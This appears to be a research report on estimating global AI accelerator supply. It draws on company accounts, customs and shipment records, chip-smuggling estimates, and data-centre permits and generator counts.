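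Amazon's Trainium provides the clearest example of a large error. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On 5 February Amazon gave the number as just over 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times too high. Epoch AI had worked from two large sites that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. A later version of the calculation shows how much depended on guesses about everything outside them:

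all Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

The two sites held about 1.03 million chips. Epoch AI assumed that they had 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips, so it estimated a total of 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3–2.7 million. Amazon's total implies that the sites held nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips, so both shares must have been close to the top of their ranges. The evidence for the sites themselves held up well. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number, though Amazon said only that the chips had "landed", which could mean that they had been delivered or that they were running.

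Huawei does not publish the figures needed to estimate sales from revenue, so Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates. For 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated 152,000 Ascend 910B chips and 653,000 of the more powerful 910C, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, possibly because it left out chips made with imported parts. Epoch AI favours SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is more detailed, and settles on 200,000 910B and 600,000 910C chips, or 530,000 H100e in total.

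Epoch AI's interval of 450,000–620,000 H100e looks too narrow given how much the estimates differ. By Epoch AI's own conversion rates, Bernstein's count comes to about 390,000 H100e, below the bottom of the range. The interval mainly reflects uncertainty around one analyst's estimate, so comparisons of Chinese and American capacity should allow for the possibility that the analyst is wrong.

Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer, is unusual in publishing how many chips it sells. Its annual report lists sales of 117,436 units in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590 accelerators. Dividing revenue by that number gives an average price of 58,760 yuan, up 26% from 2024, when one customer bought most of the output and probably received a discount. Dividing 2025 revenue by the 2024 price would have overestimated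 sales at about 139,000 accelerators. The company's 2025 sales amounted to only about 29,000 H100e of computing capacity.

### What the accounts reveal about future sales

Revenue measures past sales, but Nvidia's accounts also contain several figures that may indicate what it will sell next. The table's figures for October 2025 come from Boardroom Alpha's reproduction of Nvidia's commentary, those for January from Fortune (2026), and those for April and July from Nvidia's August commentary. Lee (2026) calculates the payment time for October 2026 in *엔비디아 3분기 실적 1,158억 달러, 외상은 왜 더 빨리 늘었나*.

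| Quarter to | Revenue ($ billion) | Inventory ($ billion) | Supply commitments ($ billion) | Average payment time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 19.8 | 50.3 | 53 days |
| January 2026 | 68.1 | – | 95.2 | – |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 25.8 | 119 | 45 days |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 31.6 | 279 | 60 days |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | – | 390 | 64 days |

Nvidia's own commentary confirms the July figure for supply commitments, which cover parts and manufacturing capacity. The October figure comes from secondary accounts of the results, including Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*.

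Such a commitment binds Nvidia to its suppliers but does not oblige any customer to buy the finished chips. The August commentary gives the years in which the money falls due but does not separate firm orders from those that Nvidia could cancel or postpone. Of the $279 billion, $92 billion fell due by January 2027, $87 billion in the following fiscal year and $88 billion in the year after that, so the total is a poor guide to the next few quarters. Even the $92 billion was well above Nvidia's cost of sales for those six months, which its October results and January outlook imply was roughly $66 billion, so some of it was probably for parts or capacity that Nvidia would use later.

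Commitments also don't rise in proportion to chips. They grew almost eightfold in the year to October 2026, while revenue doubled. Nvidia attributes the increase from $119 billion to $279 billion mainly to memory, and *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026) names long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Longer contracts and higher memory prices both increase the total without increasing the number of accelerators produced the next year.

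Nvidia's purchasing may also be a way to deny rivals enough manufacturing capacity, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* describes it. To the extent this is right, Nvidia's orders take supply that other designers would have used, and global accelerator output rises by less than Nvidia's commitments suggest.

Inventory is easier to interpret relative to the cost of sales. At the end of October 2025, Nvidia held parts and chips worth about 17 weeks of sales at cost. In July 2026 its inventory was worth 60% more in dollars but still equaled about 17 weeks of sales. Nvidia said it was preparing for Vera Rubin, but its inventory had grown no faster than its cost of sales. A rise to 25 weeks would have been more informative, although it could have meant either a large product launch or unsold chips.

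Nvidia's revenue forecasts for the next quarter have been more useful, though consistently too low. The company forecast $65 billion for the quarter to January 2026 and had revenue of $68.1 billion. Its forecasts of $78 billion for the quarter to April and $108 billion for the quarter to October were about 5% and 7% too low. An analyst could reasonably add 5% to the next forecast, as long as demand stays strong.

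The outlook also gives some early warning. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter ending 75 days later, on 31 January. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), that quarter has an extra week. Forecast revenue is therefore up 12% in total but only about 4% per week, and the total makes growth in chip sales look much faster than it is.

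In August 2026 Nvidia also gave its first full-year forecast, which was for about 70% growth in fiscal 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that the forecast drew on customers' own forecasts, which are not orders. Nvidia has since raised it to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Nvidia has no earlier full-year forecasts to compare with results, so the 5% correction for quarterly outlooks should not be applied to this one.

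Executives occasionally give the size of an order in chips. Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the August call, records an order of 2 million more GPUs for Amazon's cloud business by about July 2028. Spread evenly, that would be about 250,000 a quarter. Using such a figure requires no assumption about price, though it may count dies rather than chips. Project announcements are much weaker evidence of sales. Kress said in November 2025 that projects announced during the quarter added up to 5 million GPUs, about five times as many as Nvidia sold in those three months.

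Payment times measure how long customers take to pay:

average payment time = money owed by customers ÷ quarterly revenue × days in the quarter

In July 2026 customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, or 60 days of revenue, up from 45 days in April. At 45 days, they would have owed about $15 billion less. Nvidia said it had given certain customers with good credit ratings longer to pay on large orders. Longer terms don't make the count of chips sold wrong, but they can lead customers to order earlier than they otherwise would. This makes each quarter's sales weaker evidence that buyers can pay for more.

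### Forecasts and stocks that misled

The best-known failure of estimating future supply from Nvidia's inventory and commitments concerns the H20, a slower version of Hopper that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. The H20 brought in $4.6 billion in the spring of 2025, which would be about 400,000 chips at Epoch AI's average price of $11,400. In April the US government blocked further exports, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge, an accounting loss on H20 stock and orders it no longer expected to use. Until then, estimates of future supply made this way would have included those chips.

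Demand did not recover as Nvidia had hoped. H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were about $50 million, or roughly 4,400 chips. Kress said that sizeable orders "never materialized", and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. By then Nvidia's revenue outlook assumed no sales of data-centre computing products to China, so it was a better guide to sales there than the company's stock of chips. AMD took a similar charge of $800 million in the second quarter of 2025, after the US restricted exports of the MI308, AMD's accelerator for the Chinese market.

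Such losses can also have causes other than export rules. Intel aimed to sell $500 million of its Gaudi accelerators in 2024 and missed the target. It then forecast sales of 200,000–250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, worth about $3 billion. Intel appears to have published no separate Gaudi revenue since, and in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory. Nvidia built its record of beating its own forecasts while it could sell almost everything it made, so that record is little guide to the forecasts of designers with weaker demand.

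### Does Nvidia finance its own orders?

Nvidia also provides money and credit to companies that buy its chips. If it invests $1 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends the money on Nvidia servers, Nvidia reports $1 billion of revenue that began as its own cash. It can achieve much the same result by giving a customer longer to pay, guaranteeing the rent on a data centre, or renting back computing capacity from a cloud company that has bought its chips.

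Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, argues that Nvidia increasingly relies on such arrangements. Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers rose only 13% between the April and July quarters, while revenue from other data-centre customers rose 25%. Tunguz contends that Nvidia funded the buyers who made up for the slower growth in hyperscaler revenue, and counts $581 billion in supply commitments, guarantees, leases and shares in customers.

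That total overstates Nvidia's financing of its customers, because nearly half of it is the $279 billion that Nvidia owes its own suppliers. The relevant commitments are still large. As of July, Nvidia had promised $25 billion of future equity investments, $29 billion for cloud services and $36 billion under agreements with AI clouds that buy its equipment. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the Ohio site, where OpenAI will lease data centres filled with Nvidia hardware, on top of $3.5 billion in guarantees for AI clouds.

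Nvidia replies that the demand exists but credit is lacking, because AI clouds and developers are growing faster than lenders' confidence in them. Its commentary presents the guarantees as help with land, buildings and power. In November 2025 Kress said that cloud companies had sold out of capacity and that customers were fully using the Nvidia chips they already had. *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* (Estrada, 2026) treats the breadth of Nvidia's customer base as a rebuttal to claims of a bubble.

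Nvidia's broad customer base is less reassuring than it seems, because the customers outside the hyperscalers include young cloud companies that need Nvidia's support, and Nvidia itself says that some of their growth comes from renting capacity to hyperscalers. The claim that customers fully use their chips would be strong reassurance if outsiders could check it, but it comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips.

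The direct effect on current sales is probably modest. Nvidia planned to invest $18 billion in other companies between late July 2026 and January 2027. Even if those companies spent all of it on Nvidia chips, that would be about 7% of the $246 billion in revenue that Nvidia's results and outlook imply for the period. The indirect effect could be larger, since a company with Nvidia as a shareholder or guarantor can borrow more from others. GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* concludes that the strategy secures customers and capacity but exposes Nvidia to the risk that its partners cannot pay.

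A chip bought with Nvidia's financial help can do the same work as any other, so it belongs in a count of accelerators. Forecasts are more vulnerable, because orders from customers that depend on Nvidia's credit would probably be among the first to shrink if investors lost confidence in AI. Such orders can be uncertain, as in the Ohio project, where the 1.5 million GPUs in Nvidia's commentary are planned for data centres that are not yet finished. Nvidia's guarantees take effect in phases as the data centres become ready, with the first expected in fiscal 2029.

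## Customs records of servers and accelerators

Customs statistics are better than company accounts for finding out which country an accelerator ends up in, which company accounts seldom show. Governments publish the value of the servers and parts that cross their borders, usually by month and by trading partner. However, the statistics leave out the buyer and the chip model, and they mix AI hardware with ordinary computers.

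### How an AI server is declared

Importers and exporters declare goods under a code from the Harmonized System (HS), the international classification of traded products. The first six digits are the same in every country, and governments can add more, as the United States does with its ten-digit codes. For example, heading 8471 covers computers. Within it, 8471.30 covers laptops and 8471.50 covers processing units, including many servers.

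The right code for an accelerator depends on how much of the server is already built around it. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, give examples of products under each of the main codes:

| What crosses the border | HS code | What else the code includes |
|---|---|---|
| A packaged chip | 8542.31 | Processors for many other devices |
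| A graphics card | 8473.30 | Parts for ordinary computers |
| A board carrying several accelerators | 8471.80 | Other computer units |
| A complete server | 8471.50 | Servers without accelerators |

A rack that enters together with its storage and other equipment may fall under yet another code, 8471.49, which is for complete systems.

Converting customs values into chip counts also requires a price. If a rack costs $45,000 per accelerator, $1 billion of imports would contain about 22,000 accelerators. At that price, this is an upper limit, because some of the imports will be ordinary servers.

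### Narrow and broad measures

De Soyres and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, added up world trade under customs codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. The total was $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. They chose a narrow measure because the World Trade Organization's list of AI-related goods has about 100 product lines, including raw silicon and chipmaking machines.

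The three codes exclude laptops and most general-purpose chips, but they also exclude accelerators that cross a border as bare chips. They still include a lot of hardware unrelated to AI. In the Federal Reserve data, world imports under these codes were $20–24 billion a month in early 2022, before the AI boom, and averaged $45 billion a month in the first half of 2025. If trade in ordinary equipment had stayed at its 2022 level, AI would account for only about half of the 2025 total. Growth in these imports is therefore more informative about AI hardware than their level.

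Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, takes a much broader approach, using a large language model to rate how relevant each US import code is to building and running AI infrastructure. The model rated 645 of 18,364 codes as highly relevant, according to *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Those products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Their value had grown by 73% since 2023, while other imports had grown by 3%.

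The broad measure includes data-centre cooling and electrical equipment, some of which must be in place before the racks can run, so it could be an earlier sign of new capacity than server imports. But it also includes refined copper, whose imports rose by 150% in value. Copper is also used in houses and cars, and in 2025 traders rushed it into the United States ahead of expected tariffs.

Waugh got similar results with different prompts and with a simpler method that did not use a language model. This suggests the classification is stable, though it can't show how much of the copper went to data centres. The high- and low-relevance groups followed nearly identical trends until 2024, which is better evidence for the AI explanation.

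Horwich puts the 2025 value of these imports at $379 billion, but the 23% share is probably more reliable. $379 billion would be 23% of US goods imports only if the total were about $1.65 trillion, and it was roughly twice that. Growth of 73% to $379 billion would also mean an increase of only about $160 billion, yet Waugh estimates that the AI boom widened the US goods deficit by nearly $200 billion.

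The narrow measure is the better starting point for estimating accelerators, while the broad one is more useful for tracking data centre construction as a whole.

### Where the codes fail

The United States has a ten-digit customs code for graphics processing units (GPUs), 8542310040. De Soyres and colleagues found that imports under it were far smaller than TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply. The likely reason is that most GPUs enter the country on cards or inside servers, which have their own codes, so tracking imports by the GPU code alone would miss most of the hardware.

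Countries classify the same goods differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade with the other under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 combined. US customs recorded most of it under 8471.50, but Taiwan recorded more under each of the other two codes than under 8471.50. A comparison of 8471.50 alone would therefore show billions of dollars more in servers arriving in the United States than leaving Taiwan. Adding the three codes together removes most of the discrepancy.

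### Counting a server twice

Many servers cross more than one border before anyone uses them. Taiwanese companies assemble racks in Mexico from parts made in Asia and then send them to the United States. S&P Global's *Picture This* (2026) reports that Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026 and exported $82.9 billion to all countries. The United States took 93.9% of Mexico's server exports over the 12 months to June. If that share also held for the half-year, the two legs of the route were:

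Taiwan to Mexico: $28.4 billion

Mexico to the United States: $82.9 billion × 0.939 = $77.8 billion

Adding them gives $106.2 billion. But if all the servers from Taiwan went on to the United States during those six months, only $77.8 billion of hardware arrived there, and the sum is more than a third too high.

The overlap may be even larger, because some parts enter Mexico under other codes. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* (2026) puts Mexico's total imports from Taiwan at $43.9 billion for the same period. It also cites an estimate by the bank UBS that more than 95% of the inputs to Mexican computers and electronics come from abroad. If Mexico added 5% of the value of the servers it exported to the United States, that would be only about $3.9 billion.

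The Federal Reserve economists' $272 billion total also counts some hardware twice, because it includes a board when it enters Mexico and again when it enters the United States inside a server. If more assembly moves to Mexico, the world total will rise even if the number of accelerators does not. An estimate for one country should use only that country's imports, minus anything it re-exports.

Sources disagree about the period covered by a frequently quoted figure of $46.9 billion for Mexican server sales to the United States. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026), a post on a trade-law blog, gives it for the first seven months of 2026, while Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* gives it for the first five. Five months must be right, because the Mexican bank Banamex counts $60.4 billion by the end of June. That would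 leave $13.5 billion for June, which is plausible because sales had averaged $9.4 billion a month and were growing quickly.

Banamex's $60.4 billion is well below the $77.8 billion that S&P Global's figures imply for the same route and months. The two sources probably count different products as "servers". Estimates for 2025 differ for similar reasons. The Dallas Fed puts Mexico's exports of data-centre equipment to the United States at more than $70 billion, while The Rio Times gives $85.4 billion for exports to all countries under the whole of heading 8471, which includes laptops. Calculating a growth rate from one source's figure for the first year and another's for the second could give a badly wrong result.

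The Mexican route also makes Taiwan's direct exports to the United States a less complete record of the hardware arriving there than they used to be. *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* (Mexico News Daily, 2026) reports that Mexico's monthly server sales to the United States first exceeded Taiwan's in May 2026. Much of the hardware sold through Mexico still originated in Taiwan.

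Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, described in *Geopolitics of AI*, combines customs records with data on domestic production to estimate which countries chips end up in. It estimates that 72% of the computing capacity produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the US share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips by number, but many were less powerful models.

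Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so the method uses Taiwanese exports as a common starting point for the count. This approach will become less reliable as Nvidia, Google and Amazon turn to other packaging suppliers.

### How soon the figures appear

South Korea, home of the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, publishes trade figures three times a month. EconoTimes' *South Korea Sets First 10-Day November Export Record as Chip Shipments Surge* (2026) covers the first ten days of November, Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November* (2026) covers the first 20 days, and The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026) covers the full month. Taiwan's latest figures, for October, are in EconoTimes' *Taiwan's October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026).

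| Record | Published | Days after the period ended | Most relevant figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1–10 November 2026 | 11 November | 1 | Chips: $16.6 billion |
| South Korea, 1–20 November | 23 November | 3 | Chips: $38.5 billion, up 294% |
| South Korea, all of November | 1 December | 1 | Chips: $63.0 billion, up 259% |
| Taiwan, October | 9 November | 9 | Information, communication and audio-video products: $47.6 billion, up 73% |

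US import figures take much longer to appear. When Opportimes (2026) wrote about the computer trade on 28 April, the latest US data were for February, which had ended 59 days earlier. Worldwide totals take even longer. The Federal Reserve economists published their note in February 2026 using data through July 2025.

South Korea's export figures are published quickly and cover an early stage of production. If a batch of high-bandwidth memory leaves the country on 15 November and the accelerators that use it are sold eight weeks later, on 10 January, the 20-day figure comes out 48 days before that sale. The lead over deployment is longer still, because the accelerators must then be installed. However, the total is not specific to AI, so exports of memory to Taiwan, where most accelerators are packaged, would be a better guide.

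Simple extrapolation from the ten- and 20-day figures is also unreliable. Multiplying November's 20-day chip exports by 1.5 gives $57.7 billion for the month, which is about 8% too low because exports were heavier in the last ten days.

Taiwan's export figures and its server makers' monthly sales may come out too late to provide advance notice of servers that go straight into American data centres. Boards that still have to go through a Mexican factory take longer to get there, so the figures can provide more notice of them.

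Taiwan's October exports to the United States rose 56% to $32.9 billion, and its exports to Southeast Asia rose 84% to $18.5 billion. These totals cover goods of all kinds, though the two technology categories made up 83% of Taiwan's exports. 何 (2026), in *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*, reports that exports of integrated circuits alone rose 63% to $31.2 billion. Some of those chips will cross borders again inside servers, so adding chip exports to server exports would count them twice.

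US import data come out too slowly for most forecasts. They are more useful for checking past forecasts, because they combine ten-digit product codes with the country each product came from.

### Working days, prices and early buying

Holidays can greatly affect figures that cover only part of a month. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports double in 20 days of October on semiconductor boom* (2026), South Korea's total exports in the first 20 days of October rose by 105.4% from a year earlier, but by only 65.9% per working day. The daily averages imply 13 working days in that period, compared with 10.5 the year before.

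The same adjustment for working days reduces the increase from October to November from 40% to about 14%. Chip exports in the first 20 days rose from $27.5 billion to $38.5 billion, but November had 16 working days in that period, so exports per working day rose from $2.12 billion to $2.40 billion.

Prices are harder to remove. EconoTimes' *South Korea's Exports Cross $1 Trillion as Chip Shipments Surge* (2026) attributes part of the rise in export values to dearer memory chips. Taiwan's finance ministry also named higher electronics prices among the reasons for record exports in August, as Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand* (2026) reports. The relationship is:

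growth in volume = (1 + growth in value) ÷ (1 + growth in price) − 1

South Korea's chip exports in November were worth 3.59 times as much as a year earlier, an increase of 259%. If average prices had doubled, volume would have grown by 80%, and if they had tripled, by only 20%. An analyst can therefore infer very little about the number of chips from the export value without a price index.

Customs agencies sometimes publish quantities as well as values, but value per unit is not a true price, because a unit under 8471.50 might be a small office server or one with many accelerators. The average value per unit can triple when buyers move to larger machines, even if no machine's price has risen.

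Tariffs and export rules can shift trade from one quarter to another. De Soyres and colleagues attribute part of a surge in AI-related imports in early 2025 to buyers stocking up before trade restrictions. World imports then stayed roughly level until July, and Chinese imports fell. A forecast that extended first-quarter growth would have been much too high.

Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia showed a similar surge, reaching $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% on a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. The increase came shortly before a planned US rule that would have limited accelerator exports to many countries. Buyers may have wanted the machines before the rule took effect, or some may have planned to send them on to China, and the trade total is consistent with both explanations.

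US tariffs have probably distorted AI imports less than other goods. Horwich reports that exemptions covered about 69% of AI-relevant imports, which faced an effective tariff of 4.5%, compared with 12.1% for the rest. Importers could not count on those exemptions in early 2025, so they still had a reason to buy ahead of possible tariffs. Six-month totals smooth out some of this effect. Hardware bought early is still real hardware, but it may spend longer in a warehouse before it is deployed.

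### Records of individual shipments

A carrier issues a bill of lading for a shipment, listing the sender, the receiver, a description of the goods and usually their weight. US customs releases much of this information for cargo that arrives by sea. Data companies such as Panjiva (part of S&P Global), ImportGenius and Descartes Datamyne organise it and sell access. They also sell customs declarations from some other countries, though coverage varies widely.

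US customs records of sea shipments can link a shipment to a named company, which monthly statistics cannot. But US customs does not release the equivalent records for aircraft or trucks, so a company that flies its servers in may not appear in the data. Air freight adds little to the cost of accelerators because they are light for their value. Importers can also ask customs to withhold their names.

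Servers assembled in Mexico leave another gap in the shipping data. According to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers*, parts can arrive by ship at Los Angeles or Long Beach and reach a Mexican border factory in less than two days. The finished racks, which can weigh more than two tonnes, then enter the United States by truck. The shipping data may therefore include parts that only passed through the United States, but omit the finished racks because they arrived by road.

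C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used Southeast Asian trade data to look for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Those chips averaged about $30,000 each, and at that price the 50 shipments would contain roughly 440 chips.

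That is a tiny fraction of any serious estimate of smuggling. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, and smugglers have good reason to declare something else. The method works well for showing that a route exists, but it can't measure how much hardware moves along it.

Company import totals can reveal more when compared with other counts of the same company's hardware. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, whereas Nvidia's inspections of its sites had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 chips, worth some $1.7 billion. No court has established that these chips went to China, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) includes zero in its range for the number diverted.

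### Re-exports and smuggled chips

A re-export is a product that leaves a country in much the same state as it arrived. Most re-exports are legal, but they can hide where hardware ends up. One way to look for illegal re-exports is to compare one country's recorded exports with its trading partner's recorded imports.

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The direction of the gap is consistent with smuggling, because an exporter has to deceive the Malaysian authorities, whereas selling US-restricted chips is not illegal inside China.

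There are also innocent reasons for such gaps. The two countries may use different codes for the same goods, as the United States and Taiwan do. China attributes imports to the country where they were made, so a Malaysian-made server that travels through Hong Kong could count as Malaysian in China's figures but as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, though that would explain only a small part of a sixfold difference. Checking whether the gap shrinks when related codes and Hong Kong are included would help separate these causes from smuggling.

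A seizure in October 2026 showed how a false declaration can hide servers in export records. Malaysian customs intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another. Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026) places the seizure at Kuala Lumpur's international airport, so sea freight records would not have included the shipment. A comparison of server codes would also have missed it if the importer had used the same false description.

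Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips depend mostly on court cases and press investigations. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing capacity. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with allegations that chips left legitimate supply chains, and the other with the number of sellers in China and how much each sells.

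The CNAS (2025) estimate, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers 2024 alone. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended it to 2025. Epoch AI's comparison converts all of them to H100e:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
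| Epoch AI, from alleged diversions | To end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement supports them less than it would if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale calculation borrows CNAS's assumptions about sellers. Some of those assumptions are weakly supported. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but its researchers considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

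Epoch AI's combined interval is also narrower than either of the two intervals it combines, because averaging lets their errors partly cancel. This would be justified if the errors were independent, but some of the same chips may appear in both calculations and both use press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

The main unknown is how much smuggling anyone detects:

smuggled capacity = detected capacity that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

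Public allegations of smuggling to China add up to almost 300,000 H100e, but some are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, but the indictment specifies only $510 million that arrived there. If 130,000 H100e of the alleged total did arrive, and investigators detect 80% of smuggling, the real total would be about 160,000 H100e. It would be 520,000 at a 25% detection rate, which is Epoch AI's central assumption, and 1.3 million at 10%.

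Customs mismatches are valuable because they don't depend on investigators catching anyone. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap between China's and Malaysia's figures would be about 180,000 H100e. This single route would equal more than a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. Adding the gap to that estimate could count some servers twice, because the court cases may already include them.

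## Building permits, air permits and satellite images of data centres

Analysts can use customs records to trace a server to a country, but seldom to the building where it will run. The building is much harder to hide, because its owner needs permission from local authorities to prepare the land, put up the halls and install equipment that pollutes the air, and satellites can photograph the site at every stage. Few of these records contain information about chips, so analysts use a site's power and cooling to estimate how many accelerators it can hold.

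### What each document shows

A large data centre in the United States usually leaves several kinds of local record. Rules differ between states and counties, so the timings below are only typical.

| Document | When the developer files it | Most useful contents |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or land-use application | Before clearing the land | Site boundary, building height, planned phases |
| Tax agreement | Before or early in construction | Owner, promised investment, deadlines |
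| Water permit or supply agreement | During planning | Peak volume of water for cooling |
| Air permit to construct | Before installing generators, turbines or cooling towers | Number and size of the machines |
| Building permit | Before work on each building or interior | Floor plans, expected completion date |
| Air permit to operate | Sometimes after the site has opened | List of equipment and emission limits |

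Land-use documents are the least specific, but they can show how much a site may grow. Epoch AI's *Google Lincoln* (2026), on Google's data centre in Lincoln, Nebraska, draws on an application to the US Army Corps of Engineers that divides construction into seven phases.

In a tax agreement, a local government lowers a developer's taxes in return for investment. Epoch AI has used one to study Goodnight, a Texas campus by the developer Crusoe. Estimating a data centre's power from the promised investment depends on what the sum covers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. A promise to invest $3.8 billion could therefore mean 100 megawatts if it includes the servers, or more than 300 megawatts if it covers only land, buildings and utilities.

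Water records can help estimate the size of a site that cools its chips by evaporation. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so removing 100 megawatts takes roughly 3.6 million litres a day. The site must withdraw somewhat more, because it regularly drains water to stop salts building up. Many AI data centres use air cooling, which needs little water but more electricity, so a low water allowance does not prove that a site is small.

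Building permits can give a date close to deployment, particularly when they cover interior work. One such filing concerned the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses Nvidia chips owned by Oracle. It gave 24 December 2025 as the expected completion date for four data halls and an office in the second building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) uses that date as the day the building became fully operational, because the building looked unfinished in a September image and finished by mid-January.

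Air permits usually give the most information about a site's capacity. Nearly every data centre has backup diesel generators, which are subject to air-pollution rules because of their exhaust. Cooling towers can be too. ICAC (2025), a trade association for pollution-control companies, lists cooling systems among the sources of particulate matter at data centres, since droplets that drift out of a tower leave fine mineral dust when they dry. A single air permit may therefore list both a site's backup power and its cooling equipment.

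How early a permit appears depends on whether it covers construction or operation. Crusoe applied to build a 360-megawatt gas plant at Abilene five months before the public announcement of Stargate in January 2025, and Texas approved it six days later, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The first building was fully operational in late September 2025, about 13 months after the application. By contrast, the draft operating permit for Google's site in Omaha, from the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy (2025), dates from August 2025, about nine months after Epoch AI thinks the second building there began operating. The permit therefore gives no advance notice of the two buildings it covers, though it is still a good check on their size. Some states combine construction and operating permits. For example, a letter from Virginia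 DEQ, the state's environmental agency, grants one data centre a single permit to "construct and operate" its generators.

Permits can be hard to find because developers often apply through companies with unfamiliar names. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* gives the example of Wildcat LLC, which belonged to Meta. A Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy notice shows that Google's Omaha permits are in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC. A search for "Google" could miss them, so it helps to also search by address or type of equipment.

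### Why generator capacity can mislead

Operators often buy enough backup generators to carry a site's full load, so generator capacity can serve as a rough measure of the site's size. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* (2026), an entry for a site in Iowa, describes a building with 34 generators and 79 megawatts of IT power. If cooling and losses add 20%, the building needs about 95 megawatts, or 2.8 megawatts per generator.

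That ratio allows a rough estimate for other Google sites. Indiana Public Media's *IDEM grants Google data center developers permits for additional emergency generators* (2026) reports that Indiana allowed Hatchworks LLC, the developer of Google's site in Fort Wayne, to add 140 generators, for a total of more than 175. If the buildings resemble those in Council Bluffs, that many generators would be enough for about five buildings, with about 400 megawatts of IT power in total.

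Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below a site's peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres. An estimate of peak demand based on backup capacity would then be too low. It would be too high if the operator had bought many spares. For example, a building that needs 100 megawatts could manage with 34 generators of 3 megawatts each, but an operator that installed 40 would have 120 megawatts of backup.

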